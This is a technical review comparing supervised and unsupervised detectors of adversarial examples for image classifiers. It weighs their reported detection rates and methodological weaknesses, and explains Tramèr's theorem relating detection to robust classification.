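The bandwidth σ sets how quickly a training image's contribution falls with distance. The Bayesian uncertainty (BU) measures how much the prediction varies between runs with random units in the network switched off. Three such runs might give "cat" probabilities of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.91 for a clean image, but 0.90, 0.55 and 0.20 for an attacked one. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the measurements into a probability, learns the weights from clean, noisy and attacked images.

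LID, by Xingjun Ma and colleagues, estimates the local intrinsic dimensionality around an image, which is roughly the number of directions in which the nearby data spread out. If doubling the radius around a point brings in four times as many neighbours, the data there are two-dimensional. If it brings in eight times as many, they are three-dimensional. With distances r₁ to r_k to the k nearest neighbours, the estimate is

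LID(x) = −[(1/k) Σ log(rᵢ / r_k)]⁻¹

Four neighbours at distances of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 give a local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimate of 3.9, while distances of 0.90, 0.95, 0.98 and 1.00 give 22.6. Attacked images tend to have high values, because an attack moves an image away from the thin region where clean images lie and leaves its neighbours all about equally far away. The detector computes LID from the activations at several layers, and a logistic regression combines the results.

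NSS, by Kherchouche and colleagues, examines only the image, not the classifier. It subtracts the local average brightness from each pixel and divides the result by the local contrast. In natural photographs, the resulting values follow a characteristic curve, and tampering changes its shape. The detector describes the shape with 18 numbers and trains a support vector machine on them to tell clean images from attacked ones.

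### The comparison of eight detectors

Aldahdooh and colleagues tested these three detectors and five unsupervised ones on four datasets, with attackers unaware of the detectors. KD+BU and LID had a large advantage because each version was trained and tested on the same attack, using 70% of the test images for training and the other 30% for testing. NSS was trained only on PGD examples, at six budgets from 8 to 128 brightness levels.

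The table gives average detection rates. The CIFAR-10 averages cover 18 white-box attacks and 17 gray-box attacks, which the attacker prepared on a similar classifier.

| Detector | Learns from attacks | CIFAR-10, white-box | CIFAR-10, false positives | CIFAR-10, gray-box | MNIST, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KD+BU | yes | 46.3% | 3.9% | 26.0% | 53.0% |
| LID | yes | 67.1% | 10.0% | 30.4% | 76.1% |
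| NSS | yes | 47.9% | 6.6% | 46.8% | 77.2% |
| Feature squeezing | no | 43.9% | 5.1% | 44.5% | 94.6% |
| MagNet | no | 10.1% | 0.8% | 13.8% | 78.7% |
| DNR | no | 27.2% | 10.0% | 29.3% | 67.2% |
| SFAD | no | 51.7% | 10.9% | 65.5% | 90.0% |
| NIC | no | 78.7% | 10.1% | not run | 99.8% |

The review covers white-box, black-box and gray-box attacks on all four datasets. An unsupervised detector had the highest average detection rate in all twelve combinations of attack type and dataset. NIC came first in six, SFAD in five and feature squeezing in one.

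Neither group of detectors was consistently better. The comparison included five unsupervised detectors and only three supervised ones, so the unsupervised group had more chances to come first or last, and two of its members, MagNet and DNR, did very badly on CIFAR-10. In the white-box tests, supervised detectors had the higher unweighted average on CIFAR-10 (54% to 42%), while unsupervised ones had the higher average on MNIST (86% to 69%). On the other two datasets, the group averages were within five points of each other. An engineer therefore can't predict much about a detector's performance from whether it learned from attacks.

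The type of attack mattered more than whether the detector was supervised. LID caught 99% of PGD examples on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 16 brightness levels, while SFAD caught 53%. SFAD did better against JSMA, catching 95% to LID's 82%, and against DeepFool, catching 90% to LID's 64%. Feature squeezing caught 76% of examples from the mildest PGD attack under the L1 norm, but only 0.2% from the 16-level L∞ attack, far below the 5% of clean images that it flagged. More than half of the 18 attacks were versions of BIM or PGD, so the averages mostly reflect performance on those two.

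### What weakens the comparison

The detection rates in the table are not directly comparable because the false positive rates range from under 1% to almost 11%. A rough correction is to move every threshold to a false positive rate of 5%, assuming that clean and attacked scores follow bell curves of equal width. On CIFAR-10, NIC would then catch about 67% of attacks, LID 53%, KD+BU 51%, feature squeezing 44% and SFAD 36%. SFAD drops from third place to below both KD+BU and feature squeezing. The correction is crude, especially because each figure averages over attacks with very different results, but it shows that SFAD, the reviewers' own detector, ranked third largely because of its lenient threshold.

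Untuned settings hurt the supervised detectors too. On CIFAR-10, LID caught none of the mildest PGD examples under the L1 norm. Its false positive rate was also zero, so it had labelled every image as clean. KD+BU did the same for seven of the 17 white-box attacks on Tiny ImageNet. This may be because two of the three groups of training images (the clean ones and their noisy copies) were labelled "clean". A logistic regression that can't separate the groups will then label everything as clean. Setting the threshold on clean images would at least have made the detector flag some images, although it wouldn't have made the measurements more informative.

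NIC caught exactly 100% of the examples from all 17 white-box and four black-box attacks on Tiny ImageNet, even though the reviewers hadn't tuned its one-class models. On CIFAR-10, an easier dataset, it caught only 44% of the milder FGSM examples. The review doesn't explain the uniform result on Tiny ImageNet, which could mean that NIC detected something other than the attacks, such as a difference in how the clean and attacked images had been stored or processed.

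Whether supervised detectors perform better depends heavily on whether NIC's results are sound. Without NIC, LID would have had the highest white-box average on all three colour datasets, and the reviewers' statement about known attacks would seem much more reasonable.

### When the attacker uses another classifier

KD+BU and LID do worse in the gray-box results, even though the attackers' substitute classifier for CIFAR-10 had the same design as the real one apart from an extra dropout layer.

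At a budget of 16 levels, LID caught 98.6% of the white-box BIM examples but only 1.3% of the gray-box ones, and KD+BU fell from 99.6% to 0.2%. Both detectors had apparently learned how BIM changes one classifier's activations when it follows that classifier's own gradients. Aldahdooh and colleagues suggest that KD+BU missed the transferred examples because they had high density and low uncertainty, as ordinary inputs do.

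NSS and feature squeezing hardly changed, which makes sense for NSS because it examines only the image. SFAD's average rose from 51.7% to 65.5%. Leaving JSMA out of the gray-box test doesn't explain this rise, since SFAD had caught nearly all JSMA examples. But SFAD caught only 9% of the gray-box PGD examples with a budget of 16 levels, while NSS caught 91%.

If designers train a supervised detector only on white-box examples, an attacker without access to the real classifier can be more dangerous than one with full access, though the opposite would normally seem true. The designers could add examples made on several other classifiers, but this would require more training data and running more attacks.

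### Attacks absent from training

NSS was trained only on PGD examples, so it also shows how a supervised detector handles unfamiliar attacks. On CIFAR-10, it detected 88% to 100% of FGSM examples, which, like its training examples, change nearly every pixel by a similar amount. It detected only 5% to 14% of PGD examples under the L1 and L2 norms, compared with a false positive rate of 6.6%. The name of the attack was therefore a poor predictor of whether NSS would detect it, since changing the norm reduced detection more than changing the attack.

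Some evaluations make unfamiliar attacks look easier to detect than they are. A designer may train one detector on a mixture of attacks and report its result on each one separately. *NeuroTrace* points out that this doesn't measure performance on unseen attacks, because the detector was trained on all of them. The paper also proposes a stricter test, which trains the detector on white-box attacks and tests it on black-box ones, and then does the reverse.

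In *FeatureLens*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on one attack and tested them on others. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and DAmageNet, a ready-made set of adversarial images based on ImageNet. Their detector, FeatureLens, computes 51 statistics from the image, mostly about fine detail and edge direction, and gives them to a small classifier. They compared it with two other detectors trained on the same attacks. HSGL uses patterns of active units in the network, and AaD measures how hard it is to change the network's prediction.

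Each range in the table covers the four choices of training attack. Half the images were clean, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

| Detector | Accuracy, same attack | Accuracy, other attacks | AUC, other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FeatureLens with decision trees | 99.5–99.9% | 92.4–98.1% | 0.994–0.999 |
| FeatureLens with a support vector machine | 97.8–98.4% | 95.0–97.9% | 0.984–0.987 |
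| HSGL | 98.1–98.9% | 84.4–85.7% | 0.838–0.858 |
| AaD | 90.0–91.8% | 82.6–84.4% | 0.811–0.834 |

On other attacks, HSGL's accuracy fell by about 14 points on average and its AUC by about 0.15, so it was worse at telling attacked images from clean ones. FeatureLens lost accuracy but kept a very high AUC. It still scored attacked images higher than clean ones, but the threshold it had learned no longer suited the new attacks.

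The clearest case is a version of FeatureLens that used a small neural network. It had an accuracy of 86% and an AUC of 0.992 when trained on Carlini and Wagner's attack and tested on DAmageNet. In the bell-curve model, a detector with that AUC could reach an accuracy of about 95% with a better threshold. An engineer could recover some of the lost accuracy by setting the threshold on clean images.

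The averages for other attacks are slightly too favourable, because they include a mixed test set that contains some examples of the training attack. Yang and colleagues didn't test any of the main unsupervised detectors, so the experiment shows how much worse supervised detectors perform on unfamiliar attacks, but not whether they then perform worse than unsupervised ones.

*SpaNN* (2025) includes a comparison that addresses that question more directly, for patch attacks. These attacks paste a conspicuous pattern onto a small part of the image instead of slightly changing all of it. SpaNN finds clusters of strongly active units in an early layer, then uses a small network, trained on clean images and images with one patch, to recognise the clusters that patches cause. The comparison is with Themis, which needs no such training. Themis covers small regions that contain many active units and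 raises an alarm if the prediction changes.

On ImageNet images with one patch that fooled the classifier, Themis had an accuracy of 97.7% and SpaNN 96.7%. With four patches, Themis fell to 57.8% while SpaNN reached 97.3%, although SpaNN had trained only on single patches. SpaNN also detected a patch of a different design from its training patch, with an accuracy of 90% on photographs of people. Themis probably failed on four patches because covering one leaves the others in place, so the wrong prediction doesn't change. Its basic assumption was narrower than what SpaNN had learned from examples, which shows that an unsupervised detector can also be too specialised if its designers have one form of attack in mind.

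### The same detectors on different classifiers

*Provable Adversarial Detection* compares feature squeezing with the supervised detector by Lee and colleagues, which measures how far an image's activations lie from those of each class. The next table gives both detectors' accuracy on six attacks, of which AdvAD, PGN and BSR are recent. Guessing would again give about 50%.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18: Lee / squeezing | CIFAR-10, ViT: Lee / squeezing | ImageNet, ResNet-18: Lee / squeezing |
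|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 91.7% / 74.4% | 49.8% / 70.3% | 50.0% / 68.9% |
| Square Attack | 89.1% / 88.5% | 51.0% / 87.3% | 50.0% / 84.2% |
| Patch | 86.4% / 67.3% | 51.3% / 71.2% | 50.0% / 73.7% |
| AdvAD | 54.4% / 41.3% | 52.6% / 52.7% | 50.0% / 55.9% |
| PGN | 70.8% / 61.0% | 52.2% / 65.8% | 50.0% / 63.2% |
| BSR | 73.0% / 42.4% | 51.9% / 53.9% | 50.0% / 59.4% |

The supervised detector performed best in every row for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, while feature squeezing performed best in every row for the transformer and for ImageNet. On ImageNet, the supervised detector flagged every image, clean or attacked. Resetting the threshold would hardly have helped, because its AUC was between 0.49 and 0.55, close to chance. Such a poor result on all six attacks suggests that the detector needed a different configuration for ImageNet, so it is weak evidence about supervised detection in general.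 But an engineer might get the same result by moving such a detector to a new dataset without enough tuning.

The two most accurate detectors in these tests both learned from attacks. Across the six attacks and both CIFAR-10 classifiers, the paper's own prime-rounding detector was 94% to 99% accurate, and EPS-AD, the diffusion-based detector by Zhang and colleagues, was 90% to 98% accurate. BEYOND, which needs no attack examples, was 60% to 80% accurate. MetaAdvDet did worse, at 46% to 58%, even though it is supervised and was designed to adapt to new attacks.

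These figures call for some caution, partly because the winning detector was the paper's own, and its designers had more reason to tune it than to tune the others. Some of the other numbers can't be right. MagNet's accuracy on Square Attack is 44% in one table and 92% in another, for the same classifier and dataset. In a third table, it caught about 1% of those attacks, which is incompatible with 92% accuracy on equal numbers of clean and attacked images.

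### What a robust detector would imply

Informed attackers have defeated many supervised and unsupervised detectors. *Learning to Verify* (2026) reports that detectors based on confidence or features still miss far more of these attacks than its own detector. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a theoretical reason to doubt very strong claims of robust detection.

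The argument concerns a classifier that can also reject an input. Tramèr calls it robust for a clean image at distance ε if it labels that image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. The theorem turns any such detector into an ordinary classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the input. If it gives a label, use that label.
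2. If it rejects the input, search all images within ε/2 of the input for one that the detector accepts, and use that image's label. If there is none, guess.

Suppose a detector is robust for a picture of a cat up to a change of 8 brightness levels. An attacker changes the picture by 4 levels, and the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches all images within 4 levels of the attacked picture. The search must find at least one image that the detector accepts, because the original is only 4 levels away. Every image in the search is within 4 + 4 = 8 levels of the original, so the detector either rejects it or labels it "cat". The classifier therefore answers "cat" whichever accepted image it finds.

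The same reasoning appears in error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. The reasoning does not depend on how the detector works or what data it was trained on, so it applies to both supervised and unsupervised detectors.

Tramèr also proves the converse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, a detector can reject any input that has a differently labelled image within ε/2 of it. If an attack moves a cat image by ε and the classifier labels the result "dog", the image halfway between the two is within ε/2 of both. The robust classifier must label that halfway image "cat", so the detector rejects the attacked image. The detector also rejects clean images too close to a border between classes, so it loses some accuracy on clean data.

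Neither construction is practical. Changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 4 levels in either direction gives as many as 9³⁰⁷² images, a number with more than 2,900 digits. The theorem is still useful for checking published results. Robust classification has been tested carefully for longer than detection, so a reader can compare the classifier performance that a detector's results would imply with what the best classifiers achieve.

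For each of 14 published detectors, Tramèr estimated the implied robust accuracy by subtracting the false positive rate, the share of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%. One detector for CIFAR-10 had a false positive rate of 20%, missed at most 19% of attacks with an L2 size of up to 4.0, and had an ordinary error rate of 5%. Its implied robust accuracy was therefore at least 56%. By the theorem, a classifier could then reach 56% at an L2 distance of 2.0, where the most robust classifier known reached 10%.

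For 12 of the 14, the implied classifier was better than the best one known at the time. The table shows six detectors discussed earlier.

| Detector | Learns from attacks | Dataset | Claimed distance | Implied accuracy at half the distance | Best known accuracy there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | yes | MNIST | L2, 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| KD+BU | yes | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Lee and colleagues | yes | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 20 levels | 81% | 59% |
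| Miller and colleagues | no | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| NIC | no | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 4 levels | 96% | 85% |
| Feature squeezing | no | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |

The published detection rates may still be accurate for the attacks in the original experiments. The theorem concerns the worst possible change within a given distance, but most of these experiments used attackers who didn't know about the detector. A detector can catch 99% of such attacks without being robust, so that rate doesn't show that it would catch 99% of all possible attacks within the same distance.

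Even a test with informed attackers can be too weak. One of the 14 detectors seemed to withstand informed attacks of L2 size up to 8.9 on MNIST. That is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could have replaced one digit with another.

The classifier that these detectors imply is impossibly slow. In the detectors' defense, a slow classifier might well be more robust than today's fast ones. Tramèr can't rule this out, but doubts it. Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked images, can already reach 100% accuracy on the attacked training images of CIFAR-10. The difficulty is with new images, which suggests that classifiers lack data more than computing power, and the construction adds no data.

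Results with mathematical guarantees fit this view. In 2021, the best certified classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 4 levels, and 33% for up to 8. A certified detector, which can reject inputs, had 37% for up to 8 levels and 32% for up to 16. The detector thus had similar accuracy at about twice the distance, as the theorem predicts.

The theorem doesn't apply to patch attacks when patch size is measured in the usual way, as the number of adjacent pixels covered. Its proof adds two distances, which requires a measure that obeys the triangle inequality, and this one doesn't. The theorem therefore can't be used to predict how well a patch detector such as SpaNN could do.
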